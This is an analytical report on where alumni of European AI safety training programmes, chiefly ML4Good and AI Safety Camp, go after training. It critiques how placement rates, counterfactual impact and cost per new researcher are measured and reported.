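# Where alumni of European AI safety training programmes end up

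## The programmes, the destinations and how alumni are counted

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of control. Technical researchers test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, study its inner workings, and look for ways to train it to behave as its developers intend. Others work on policy, drafting rules for the companies that build the most capable models or advising the officials who enforce them. Since 2018, several short programmes in Europe have trained people for both kinds of job. Some have published what their alumni went on to do, where "alumni" means everyone who completed the programme, whatever they did afterwards.

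People train this way partly because universities offer little that fits. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that the field still has no agreed framework, that its most useful lines of research may not exist yet, and that AI has advanced too quickly for universities to cover the work alone. ERA (2026), which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, adds that few people have learned to work across technical and policy questions. Both organisations host or run training, so they have an interest in making these arguments. Still, a doctorate takes years and the shortest of these programmes takes about a week, which matters to people who expect the critical period to be short.

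*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, not all of them European, and put spending on AI safety training at $70 million or more. It also cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026.

### Four kinds of programme

A bootcamp is a short, full-time course, usually residential. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day camps for about 20 people, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. The organisers cover tuition, meals and accommodation, while participants pay for their travel, with some help for those who need it. The camps are for people who have already taken a first step, such as an introductory course, and want to move on to a fellowship, a job or their own project. Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told Gaspar in an interview that an average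 camp costs about €30,000, or roughly €1,500 per participant. Bootcamps can run longer. Fox describes ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for safety work, as lasting four to five weeks.

In a project camp, people learn by working on a real project in a team. AI Safety Camp ran its 2026 edition online from January to April. A project lead proposes a topic, the organisers help refine it, and the lead then picks a team from the applicants. Leads give at least ten hours a week, and the 2023 edition asked the same of team members, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. The organisers had no money for stipends when they invited leads for 2026, so the main demand on participants is unpaid time. The intended next step is less defined than a bootcamp's. Participants find out whether the work suits them, and a project that goes well may win a grant or grow into an organisation.

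Fellowships pay people to do supervised AI safety research for a few months. LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, lasts 13 weeks and gives each participant £15,000 for living expenses, along with food, office space and flights. Participants spend the first week weighing up possible projects and the other twelve writing a paper in teams of three or four. The programme's stated aim is for them to get full-time jobs in AI safety. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge is also paid and lasts ten weeks. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the best fellows can stay on in funded full-time positions for six months or more.

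Policy fellowships differ because experience inside an institution counts for more in policy than a paper does. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* describes an eight-week reading group and a week of meetings in Brussels, after which the strongest fellows move to a paid placement in a think tank, government or international organisation. Talos pays for these placements, which last four to six months, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025), a notice from CFG, one of the host organisations. A Talos fellow on placement, or a Cambridge fellow on an extension, can therefore look employed while the programme is still paying them.

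Student groups and introductory courses require the least commitment. AI Safety Collab offers a five-week course, with an orientation week followed by four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. Local groups in Europe and elsewhere recruit the participants, and a central team handles applications and scheduling. AISIG, a student group in Groningen, runs free eight-week courses that take about four hours a week, according to its notice *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened*. The usual next step is more training. Completion matters more here than in a residential camp. At AI Safety Collab, 54% of recent participants finished, so nearly half never became alumni.

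According to the essay *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, most programmes select and produce researchers, although the field has a greater shortage of people who can run organisations or do advocacy.

People also move between the four kinds of programme. Someone might take a course at university, attend a bootcamp the next summer, win a fellowship and then find a job, and all three programmes could fairly list that person as a success. Adding up the programmes' totals would count this one new researcher three times.

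### What counts as European

A programme counts as European if it runs in Europe, including the UK, regardless of its participants' nationalities. LASR Labs helps people without the right to work in the UK to get visas, so a London cohort can come from anywhere, and an alumnus who later leaves Europe may be going home. ML4Good has expanded to other continents, so its overall totals can include camps outside Europe.

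AI Safety Camp is hard to classify as European. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* describes a remote programme that draws newcomers from places such as India, so somebody could complete it without visiting Europe. It is still worth including because it is the oldest of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, and the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. But its alumni start out more geographically scattered than LASR's, so a low share of them in London would not mean that many had left.

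### Six destinations

Programmes describe their alumni's careers differently, often as a list of employers. Sorting the outcomes under six headings makes them easier to compare. Both clear and borderline cases need a rule for sorting them.

| Destination | Who falls under it | A borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| London | People doing AI safety work in London once the programme is over | A fellow living there on a 13-week stipend does not count yet |
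| The Bay Area | People doing AI safety work in or around San Francisco, Berkeley included | Someone in Europe who works remotely for a Californian employer does not count |
| European academia | Doctoral students, postdocs and faculty working on AI safety at European universities | A PhD student at Imperial College counts here and under London |
| European policy | People working on AI policy for governments, parliaments, international bodies or think tanks in Europe | A placement that the programme pays for is still training |
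| A newly founded organisation | Alumni who founded or co-founded an organisation that works on AI safety | Early employees do not count as founders |
| Work outside AI safety | Alumni whose job or study lies elsewhere | An engineer at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) who works only on products belongs here |

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office that Fox and colleagues opened in September 2023. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry dates LISA's registration as a charity to January 2025. LISA houses small organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, along with individual researchers and several training programmes, including LASR and ARENA. A fellow can train at LISA and then take a job in the same building. Working "at LISA" usually means working for one of its tenants, so the name alone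 doesn't identify an employer.

The AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is part of the British government and hires people directly. It was set up in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), and it evaluates advanced models, does research and coordinates with other countries. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, announced the new name and said it reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Programmes kept using the old name for some time, so both names in an alumni list refer to one employer. A London job there counts under London, and also under European policy if the person works on policy rather than testing models, but a list of employers alone doesn't show which work the person does.

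When Fox and colleagues wrote, London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices. They also knew of many people who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. That makes London a plausible first choice for Europeans, though it isn't evidence of how many go there.

The six headings overlap and also leave gaps. A hypothetical alumna who works as a researcher at a policy institute in London while finishing a PhD on AI safety in Zurich falls under London, European policy and European academia. Ten alumni like her would produce thirty entries, so the shares can add up to far more than 100%, and subtracting the other five destinations from the total doesn't give the number of people who left the field. A technical researcher at an established non-profit in Prague fits none of the six headings,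 and neither does someone still looking for a first job in the field.

Programmes themselves more often publish a placement rate, the share of alumni they count as working in AI safety. Each programme decides for itself which roles count, so two placement rates of 70% could describe quite different groups of people. LASR Labs names OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities among the places where its alumni have gone. AI Safety Camp also lists a job at OpenAI, but its organisers add that they consider positions there harmful on balance. ML4Good includes MATS, a research fellowship that started in Berkeley, among the organisations where alumni have found roles, so some of the outcomes a programme reports may be further training.

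### Four ways of counting

Organisers can hand out a survey on the last day, while everyone is still in the room, so nearly everybody answers. The survey covers what people learned, how they liked the programme and what they plan to do, but not what happens later. On her last day, Lena could have reported only that she hoped to find something in London.

An alumni survey sent months or years later records alumni's actual jobs, along with details that only they know, such as whether Lena regards the institute or the PhD as her main work. It misses people who don't reply, and the response rate, the share of all alumni who answered, shows how large that group is. Only two of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published a response rate for the survey behind their career claims. To get more replies, ML4Good asks participants before the camp to commit to answering its surveys, although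 Oliveira told Gaspar that nobody signs anything formal.

Profile tracing doesn't require replies. Someone looks up each person on LinkedIn, personal websites and publication lists, and records what they appear to be doing now. This picks up alumni who ignore surveys, but it misses people who have no public profile or haven't updated theirs. A job title such as "research engineer" may not show whether the work concerns safety, and Lena's profile might list the institute but not Zurich. The largest collection that Thomas-Walters found dates from January 2024, when Chris Clay had assembled more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships. That is already old for a field where people change jobs within months. For future studies, Thomas-Walters proposes a fixed test of whether someone works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. An outsider could largely check this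 from public pages.

In an outside assessment, someone who does not run the programme gathers or checks the evidence, often using both surveys and tracing. The assessor has less at stake in a flattering answer, but still misses whatever the programme never recorded. Independence alone also cannot establish the counterfactual, which is what Lena would have done without the programme. Such assessments are rarely public, though private ones may be more common. In a reply under Thomas-Walters's audit, MATS says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, has studied MATS in detail several times without publishing the results.

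Many of the figures in circulation have no stated method. AI Safety Camp lists many jobs and founders in a fundraising appeal, and its organisers say openly that these are only the positions they know about. This is enough for a minimum but not for a percentage, because nobody has looked for the rest. To be of much use, a figure needs a numerator, a denominator, a date and a method. Talos Network gives the first three, with 58 of 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 in relevant roles, but does not explain how it found out. LASR Labs gives 90% for its previous cohorts without saying how many people that covers.

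## ML4Good: bootcamps that began in France

ML4Good began in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a non-profit that encourages scientists to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. EffiSciences also tried hackathons, talks and university seminars, but Oliveira said in an interview with Gaspar that bootcamps were the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. ML4Good has since become a separate organisation. In the year of the interview, it had two full-time employees and planned 12 camps. EffiSciences estimated the results of the first two camps in 2023, and ML4Good published a fuller impact assessment in 2026.

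### The 2026 impact assessment

ML4Good originally used the assessment in a funding application and didn't publish it. Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 programmes did not include ML4Good, but the organisation's programme director, who posts on the EA Forum as jack s, commented under the audit that ML4Good had published the assessment the day before, prompted by the audit. The comment describes the method but gives no results.

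According to jack s, ML4Good published the response rate of its alumni survey and tried to extrapolate to non-respondents. It also published a fully loaded cost per outcome and put caveats next to its headline figure. It chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, though not before the camps ran. The survey had no comparison group, but jack s said ML4Good would aim to have one for the next cohort.

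The extrapolation matters because alumni with good news may be more likely to reply. Suppose a programme has 200 alumni, of whom 100 answer the survey and 50 say they work in AI safety. The placement rate then depends on what the organisers assume about the 100 who didn't reply. If those alumni work in AI safety at the same rate as the respondents, the total is 100 people, or 50%. If none of them do, it is 50 people, or 25%.

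Any estimate in between needs some evidence. The organisers could look at the people who replied only after several reminders, since they are probably more like the non-responders than those who replied promptly. They could also look up the profiles of a sample of non-responders. If 5 out of 20 worked in AI safety, a reasonable guess would be that 25 of the 100 non-responders do, which brings the total to 75. In the comment, jack s doesn't specify which assumption ML4Good made, and in this example the choice could double the result.

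ML4Good has particular reason to worry about alumni it doesn't hear from. Oliveira said there was little follow-up after a camp apart from surveys, updates and occasional meetups at conferences. Alumni who still work in the field are more likely to attend those conferences, so the organisers can more easily stay in touch with them than with those who returned to ordinary software jobs.

A fully loaded cost includes all of the organisation's spending, such as central staff and recruitment, as well as the camp itself. Oliveira's average of €30,000 per camp goes mostly on teachers, teaching assistants and other camp staff, with the venue as the second-largest item. One camp for 20 people cost €22,000, while another cost about €40,000 after the organisers planned for 30 people and 26 came. She didn't say whether the average included the two full-time employees' salaries. If it didn't, a cost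 per outcome based on that average would be too low.

Choosing the outcome measures before the survey stops the organisers from deciding, after seeing the answers, that, for example, a part-time reading group counts as a success. But it protects less than choosing them before the camp, because by the time ML4Good wrote its survey, staff may already have known informally what some alumni were doing and could have picked measures on which those alumni would score well.

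The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group, although ML4Good has most of what it needs to create one. A camp typically attracts 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 people and admit about 20, which leaves about 20 rejected interviewees who could form the comparison group. Twelve camps a year would produce about 240 of them. But the interview mainly tests motivation and career plans. If ML4Good rejects people because they seem less determined to work on AI safety, fewer of them will end up doing so whether or not the camp helps, and the comparison will overstate the camp's effect.

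Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised a different objection in a comment on the same audit. They roughly estimated that the three best participants in a camp of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing people on either side of the admission cutoff would reveal very little about those three.

### The first count, from 2023

Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported on the first two French camps in 2023. They counted 16 of the 36 participants (44%) as "highly involved" in AI safety, and credited the camps with 7.4 "counterfactual full-time equivalents", or 3.7 per camp. They didn't explain how they found out what participants were doing, though with only 36 people they may have already known.

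The early camps lasted ten days, with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees in a rented lodge in the countryside. Trainees at first spent about seven hours a day on technical work, and went from the basics of a programming library to building a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. In the evenings they discussed AI safety literature. EffiSciences modelled the camp on MLAB, a longer and more expensive bootcamp, and shortened it because it thought most of the benefit came from getting people started. Dana and colleagues wanted trainees to realise that they could do meaningful work within two years.

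The 7.4 is an estimate of how much AI safety work EffiSciences added, in full-time equivalents. The organisers estimate how much time each person will spend on AI safety, subtract the time that person would have spent on it anyway, and add up the differences. For example, someone who will work on AI safety full-time but would have done so without the camp adds nothing. Someone who will work on it half-time and would otherwise never have started adds 0.5. Someone who will work on it full-time and had an even chance of doing so without the camp also adds 0.5. Together, these three people count as one counterfactual full-time equivalent.

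Each of those estimates is a judgement by people assessing their own programme. Dana and colleagues published the totals without the figures for each person, so nobody else can tell how much they subtracted. The measure is also a forecast, because they define it as the work that people will do "in the coming months", yet they interpret the result as 3.7 new full-time people having started work after each camp. In 2023 they couldn't have known whether those people would still be working on AI safety a year later.

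"Highly involved" is a much looser standard than having a job. Dana and colleagues use "highly engaged", apparently with the same meaning, for people who are convinced of the problem and are working on it in some way. This includes doing policy work or an internship, but also writing blog posts, helping to teach a course or continuing to study the subject. All 16 could have met that description without having an employer in the field, so the 44% isn't comparable to the 70% that Talos Network reports for alumni in relevant roles.

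Across all of EffiSciences' activities, Dana and colleagues counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents, or a little over half of a full-time job each on average. In the same post, they wrote that 30 students were already orienting their careers towards AI safety. The 43 may include EffiSciences' own founders and volunteers, since they list the founding of its AI safety unit among the activities with results.

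The cost figures also changed between the two dates. EffiSciences put the cost of its early camps at about €900 per participant, or €32,400 for all 36. Dividing that total by 7.4 gives roughly €4,400 per counterfactual full-time equivalent. A camp that cost €30,000 and had the same effect would cost about €8,100 per equivalent. Dana and colleagues don't say whether the €900 included any pay for the organisers, and EffiSciences relied heavily on volunteers, so some of the increase may be pay for work that volunteers used to do.

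### Where alumni are known to work

The 2023 count didn't sort people by city or employer. ML4Good's advertisements name employers but give no numbers. In its call for the late-summer and autumn camps, ML4Good (2026) listed six organisations where alumni had taken roles: UK AISI, the European Commission, MATS, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Its call for the spring camps listed the Centre for Human-Compatible AI instead of the Future of Life Institute. These lists show only that at least one alum went to each organisation, and the organisers had good reason to pick the most impressive names.

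| Destination | Evidence from the 2023 count and the 2026 calls | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| London | UK AISI is on both employer lists | At least one person, if the job was in London |
| The Bay Area | The Centre for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, is on the spring list | At least one person; a role at MATS could be training or a job |
| European academia | No employer on either list is a European university | No count |
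| European policy | The European Commission is on both lists | At least one person, if the role concerned AI |
| A newly founded organisation | The Lausanne AI Alignment group grew out of the first camp | One group; no figure for its founders |
| Work outside AI safety | In 2023, 20 of 36 participants were not "highly involved" | No count of people who left the field |

The 20 people in the last row have not necessarily left AI safety. The early camps mainly attracted students, and someone who went back to finish a degree could easily have returned to the field a year later. Equally, some of the 16 may have lost interest.

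The table counts policy staff at CeSIA and SaferAI under European policy but has no row for technical researchers at either organisation. It could therefore omit ML4Good graduates who stayed in France to do technical research. The lists may also include alumni of camps outside Europe, such as one for Latin America that ML4Good ran with a partner in Colombia.

### Groups that grew out of the camps

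The best evidence for an organisation founded by alumni is the Lausanne AI Alignment group in Switzerland, which Dana and colleagues call a spinoff of the first ML4Good camp. With help from EffiSciences, the group ran its own camp in February 2023 and planned another for September. Dana and colleagues don't mention how many of its founders had attended the first camp or whether anyone was paid, so it may have been closer to a student group than an employer.

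This kind of outcome could matter more than its single row in the table suggests, because if a few people from one camp go on to run others, their own alumni may soon outnumber the original group. EffiSciences left such effects out of its estimate of 7.4, which it noted would be higher if it included the camps it had helped others launch. Including those camps could count the same people twice, though, since the Lausanne group could reasonably claim them too.

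The German camp has a weaker link to alumni. EffiSciences helped three organisers set it up in 2023, but Dana and colleagues don't identify them as alumni. The organisers might have borrowed the teaching materials without having been participants. The camp ran again in 2024, and *Reflections on ML4Good* is a participant's account of that edition. The participant was new to AI safety and valued the chance to build a network and find out what opportunities existed.

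ML4Good lists CeSIA as a place where alumni have worked, but that does not mean alumni founded it. The teachers and organisers who ran the first camps, rather than alumni, turned those camps into ML4Good.

The published evidence supports one new group from the first two camps. Even one is more than might be expected from thirty-six people, but a spinoff from the first camp may be unusual, because early participants in a new field have more gaps to fill. Someone who attended a camp in France in 2026 would find several organisations already doing what the Lausanne group set out to do.

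### The shortage of first internships

Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into AI safety research as clogged. Many of the people they trained could not find a first internship or programme, and EffiSciences struggled to help them take the final step into research. They were describing trainees in general and didn't mention a country. The evidence about France comes from the university seminar that EffiSciences taught, where many of the strongest students looked for internships in France but couldn't find any relevant to AI safety.

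It seems fair to read the two remarks together, since the early camps and the seminar both drew on French universities. But the remarks are impressions from people running the programmes. Nobody published how many students looked for an internship, how many found one, or what the others did instead.

This shortage could lead people to leave the field or the country. Many French master's programmes require an internship, so a student who can't find one in AI safety has to take one in something else. A bank or a software company may then offer a permanent job, and after a year or two the student has a career outside the field. Other students might leave France. Dana and colleagues name one existing option, MATS, which started in Berkeley, so somebody in Paris might have to move to California to take a first step towards research, before deciding where to settle.

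Dana and colleagues thought that PhD positions were also scarce, so people needed exceptional talent or motivation to get one. In France, AI ethics research was better established in universities than AI safety research, and students could feel that they had to choose between an academic career and working on safety. EffiSciences hoped that more accepted research topics would let them do both. If PhD positions were as scarce as Dana and colleagues thought, few of the early alumni would have ended up working on AI safety in European academia, even if many of them stayed at university.

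EffiSciences' experience with its alumni suggests another reason why people drifted away. In November 2022 it set up four groups of five students, most of whom had already attended a camp, to work on AI safety projects. The groups had no regular mentor, and although they could ask for help, nobody did. Those that met online had trouble finding a time and soon stopped meeting. Some members lost motivation or found that they had no time.

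Some people who had recently spent ten intense days on the subject gave up once they had to organise the work themselves. This could have happened without a shortage of internships. An internship might have kept them going by providing a supervisor and a reason to turn up. But they may also have discovered that they didn't want to do this kind of work, in which case more vacancies wouldn't have helped. It is hard to tell which explanation matters more without asking them.

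EffiSciences recommended that anyone repeating the study groups provide a weekly reading list and mentoring at least every three weeks. Its own weekly meetings in Paris, which included a talk, a discussion and time to work together, had grown from a couple of people to about 15. It also planned to offer internships, had already taken on one research intern, and was considering a research lab in the city.

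These observations date from 2023. ML4Good's 2026 advertisements mention CeSIA and SaferAI, which shows that French organisations have since given roles to at least some alumni. The advertisements don't show how many beginners those organisations take, and a student who needs a first internship is little helped by a job meant for an experienced policy researcher.

### From students to professionals

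ML4Good has partly responded to the difficulty of placing alumni by recruiting different people. Oliveira, who was not there at the start, believed that the first camps had mainly attracted students from the founder's university, probably at master's or doctoral level. By the time of the interview, ML4Good was also trying to attract people with jobs in industry. She said the board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than it had before, and wanted people who could contribute immediately instead of going through several fellowships first. She also said professionals were easier to place, because many of the jobs that needed filling did not require an academic background.

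According to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a £114,504 grant in January 2025 for camps aimed at early-career professionals. At Oliveira's average cost, this would pay for between four and five camps.

The governance track widened the intake further. Oliveira said it was for people such as think-tank staff, people with some government experience, and people with unusually large networks. About 40% of its curriculum came from the technical camp. One participant in the Lyon camp, who wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*, was a mid-career professional from India living in Germany. They had managed projects but had no background in machine learning, so the early technical camps would have been a poor fit. They had come across AI governance in a book on careers, later saw the camp on a job board, and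 wanted to test whether the arguments about AI risk held up in discussion.

This change makes it harder to compare the camps over time. An experienced civil servant can move into an AI policy job within months, while a second-year student may not be looking for a job at all. If ML4Good admits more civil servants and fewer students, its placement rate will probably rise even if participants learn nothing new at the camp. The mix of destinations should change too. Two of the four European camps that ML4Good scheduled for September and October 2026 were on the governance track, so a growing share of alumni may be heading for policy work.

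The change's effect on ML4Good's counterfactual impact is less clear. A professional who leaves a secure job because of an eight-day camp has made a large career change that might never have happened otherwise. But ML4Good now selects heavily for people who already intend to work on AI safety. Oliveira said that motivation and future plans mattered more in the interview than technical background. She also said that reaching people outside the organisation's existing circles was one of its main difficulties.

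Some people at the first camps were new to the subject. EffiSciences thought much of the camps' value lay in getting these people started, and its figure of 3.7 full-time equivalents per camp was meant partly to measure that. A later camp full of determined professionals could easily place more of its alumni in jobs and still have less effect on their careers.

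## AI Safety Camp: an outside assessment that traced 101 participants

ML4Good assessed itself, but AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for an outside assessment, which Holton and Yagudin published in January 2024. They surveyed alumni from every camp and looked up the careers of 101 participants from three of the camps.

### From European venues to video calls

The first three camps took place in Europe in 2018 and 2019, according to the announcement *Application deadline EXTENDED to January 19th for AI Safety Camp*. The first was on Gran Canaria. For the second, in Prague, participants prepared in online study groups for seven weeks, then spent ten days together. The organisers planned to hold the fourth in Toronto in 2020 but cancelled the gathering and arranged an online camp instead, according to the *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar*.

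In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, a co-organiser explained that the camp had relied on mentors only at its sixth edition, although Holton and Yagudin describe it as matching people with a research mentor. At the first five camps, participants thought up projects together and then split into teams, which sometimes put people together who wanted different things. Since the eighth camp, project leads have picked their own teams. The lead is not always the most senior member of the team.

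The new format saved the organisers so much work that the camp could grow. The fifth edition had 22 participants, according to statistics from AI Safety Camp. The ninth had 159 participants and only two staff, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Admission is still fairly open, with project leads accepting 192 of 420 applicants for the tenth edition.

Arb traced people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online. The fourth camp had 32 participants by Arb's count and the fifth had 22, which leaves 47 of the 101 for the sixth. Nearly half of the people traced therefore seem to have attended the one camp that relied on mentors, so the results may not apply to the much larger camps that came later.

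### What the survey and the tracing found

Only 24 people answered the survey, about 10% of all camp participants. Of these, 17 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Four (17%) thought the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Elsewhere in the assessment, Holton and Yagudin say five people called the camp pivotal. With so few replies, one person changes the share by about four percentage points.

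Among all 249 participants, the share could be from 1.6%, if the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, to 17%, if non-respondents resembled respondents.

Arb looked for participants who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one work afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. It found 21 among the 101. In total, 48 people had published something on AI or AI safety, so at most 27 had done so before the camp. The number may be lower, because some people's only publication may have been their camp paper. Another 19 had written only less formal pieces, such as posts on the forum LessWrong. Arb found no written work on AI by the remaining 34.

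Publications are a rough way to tell who works on AI safety. An AI paper unrelated to safety would have counted, which makes the 21 too high. But an alumnus who drafts technical standards or runs a training programme may never publish. The sixth camp was also in 2022, less than two years before the assessment came out, and a beginner could easily need longer than that to finish a first paper.

Holton and Yagudin then tried to judge which of the 21 would have got there without the camp. They removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9% of the 101 participants, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. This rule could misjudge people in either direction. An experienced machine learning researcher might never have considered safety without the camp, and a student with no research experience might have decided on it years earlier.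 Holton and Yagudin acknowledge the second problem, noting that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone whose involvement jumps afterwards may have become more involved anyway. They had no comparison group of rejected applicants to help them check this.

Their final estimate was that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They were 70% confident in that range if the camp continued in the same form. Holton had expected almost all participants to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

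The survey's 17% is about twice the 7.9% from tracing. Holton and Yagudin thought the survey figure was too high because surveys attract people with strong opinions. That seems likely, but it may not explain the whole gap. The survey also covered the in-person camps, and its respondents reported what had influenced them, whereas the tracing relied on inferences from what participants had published.

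Neither percentage includes people who would have worked in AI safety anyway but started sooner because of the camp. An alumnus of the third camp estimated that it had brought forward their full-time work in the field by at least 18 months, and one from the eighth estimated a year or more. EffiSciences' measure for the French bootcamps could have counted part of that extra work, but Arb's counts only people who would never have joined the field otherwise.

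### The cost of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp would have 100 participants a year and cost between $60,000 and $300,000. At a conversion rate of 5%, that gives five new researchers a year, and at 10% it gives ten. There are four possible combinations:

- $60,000 divided by ten researchers is $6,000 each.
- $60,000 divided by five is $12,000 each.
- $300,000 divided by ten is $30,000 each.
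- $300,000 divided by five is $60,000 each.

The published headline of $12,000–30,000 uses only the middle two estimates, each of which combines a favourable assumption with an unfavourable one. That makes it a reasonable central range, but the full range is much wider. The same calculation with the rates Arb observed gives the following costs.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
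|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| The same four, assuming no effect on anyone else | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,400 | $187,000 |
| Traced participants who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Those of the 21 without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $7,600 | $37,900 |

The size of the budget depends mostly on whether the camp pays its participants. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects with three organisers, or $300,000 to run 40 projects and pay stipends of $1,500 per project lead and $1,000 per team member. Arb's calculation uses the same conversion rates for both budgets, so stipends can only raise the estimated cost per new researcher. In practice, they might help some people finish their projects or allow people to join who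 couldn't otherwise afford to.

Past camps cost much less than either budget. The fifth cost $10,191, or $463 per participant. If all 101 people whom Arb traced had cost that much, the eight new researchers would have cost about $5,800 each. But even if the fifth camp's five organisers had kept all the money, they would have earned only about $2,000 each over the four-month camp, so a programme that paid its staff normally could not match that figure.

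Holton and Yagudin compared their result with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers. The fund paid about $53,000 for a year of training and $80,000 for a year of research. When comparing with research grants, they put the cost of a new researcher at about $40,000. This is close to the $37,900 in the table but above their headline range, and they don't explain why.

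A commenter from MATS objected that paying researchers and training them are not real alternatives, because a funder can't support good researchers whom nobody has trained. They also thought mentors were scarcer than money. If so, the camp's ability to run without mentors could matter more than its low cost.

The value of a new researcher also depends on how long they stay in the field, which Arb had not measured for alumni. In the comments, Holton first assumed ten years of work at a cost of $30,000 per researcher, or 333 years of research per $1 million. A commenter pointed out that another model discounted future work by 20% a year and gave engineers much less weight than scientists. Holton then lowered the figure to about 75, and noted that a three-year delay before people started would halve that.

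### Arb's ties to the camp

Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community. One of them, Yagudin, co-wrote the assessment. The directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft before publication. Holton and Yagudin disclosed all this in a note they added to the assessment.

Arb is also a product of the camp. Ellen lists it among the organisations that grew out of conversations at camps, and Holton and Yagudin give an Arb co-founder as their example of a typical researcher the camp produced. That example came from the survey, where each answer had a large effect on the results.

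In a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an organiser explained that one director had deliberately stepped back and put Holton, who had no connection to the camp, in charge. The organiser still thought readers should take the report "with a grain of salt". The tracing is less vulnerable than the survey because others could repeat the publication search. But deciding which 13 of the 21 people to discount took judgement, and Arb did not publish its reasons for each person.

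One commenter objected to treating the camps as a single programme because their format, leaders and participants varied so much. Holton agreed that the early camps had probably attracted more committed people, and trusted the tracing more for that reason. Another commenter, who had attended a camp, said the main benefit was gaining the confidence to try, and guessed that this effect was 20 times stronger in person. If that is even partly right, the three European camps may have changed more careers than the online ones that Arb traced.

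An organiser also rejected the idea that people move steadily from one programme to the next. Participants arrive at very different stages, and some attend more than one camp.

Most alumni who commented on the fundraising post were enthusiastic. One credited the sixth camp with their career in AI safety, and estimated that four of the six people on their team at Apollo Research had attended a camp. But people who comment on a fundraising post are likely to be supporters, and this commenter had given €5,000. The organisers also mentioned a participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else with the time. They said Arb would publish a second report, with interviews of the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered.

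### Where alumni are known to have gone

In the appeal for the eleventh camp, Ellen credited alumni with founding 10 organisations and taking 43 jobs in AI safety. The list of positions below that claim includes 10 organisations with alumni founders, but the figure of 43 jobs is harder to reproduce. The list contains 29 jobs, one contract, four scholarships, seven internships and at least 16 founders. The total is 41 without the founders, or 45 if only jobs and founders are counted.

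Holton and Yagudin quoted an earlier version of the list, which had 22 jobs and eight organisations with alumni founders. The later version added seven jobs and two organisations, and removed nothing. It still includes seven positions at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in April 2024. The list records positions that alumni have held at some point, so it can't show how many work in AI safety now.

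| Destination | Positions on Ellen's list and other evidence | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| London | Nine jobs at Apollo, Conjecture, Google DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk; three founders of Apollo and BlueDot Impact | A minimum, if they worked at the head office |
| The Bay Area | Four jobs at Redwood Research, OpenAI and MATS, plus a contract at Anthropic and three internships | A minimum, with the same condition |
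| European academia | One job and four scholarships at the Oxford institute; a doctoral student in Bristol | No count, because the list leaves out PhD students |
| European policy | Two jobs at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance; one planned move to Brussels | No count of jobs in government |
| A newly founded organisation | At least 16 founders of ten organisations | A minimum; the same person could appear twice |
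| Work outside AI safety | One survey respondent had left the field | No count; the 34 traced people without written work may have other roles in it |

About twice as many of the listed jobs were at organisations based in London as at those based in the Bay Area. That fits a programme with European roots, but four of the nine London jobs were at Apollo, where alumni were among the founders and may have hired people they knew. People also may not live near their employer's head office. Google DeepMind has staff in California, and an intern at a Berkeley institute might have worked remotely.

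The founders are more scattered. Apollo and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, are in London, but other alumni co-founded a research group in Prague and the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Stop AI, a protest group, is in the Bay Area. Ellen names only three organisations that came out of conversations at the camp: Arb, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. AI Standards Lab began as a project at the eighth camp and went on to work on EU standards. For the other seven organisations, the evidence shows only that a founder had attended the camp.

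Projects that began at a camp later received $1.4 million in grants, about 65% of which went to two of them. A project on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000, and one on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, which Ellen appears to lead, received $305,000.

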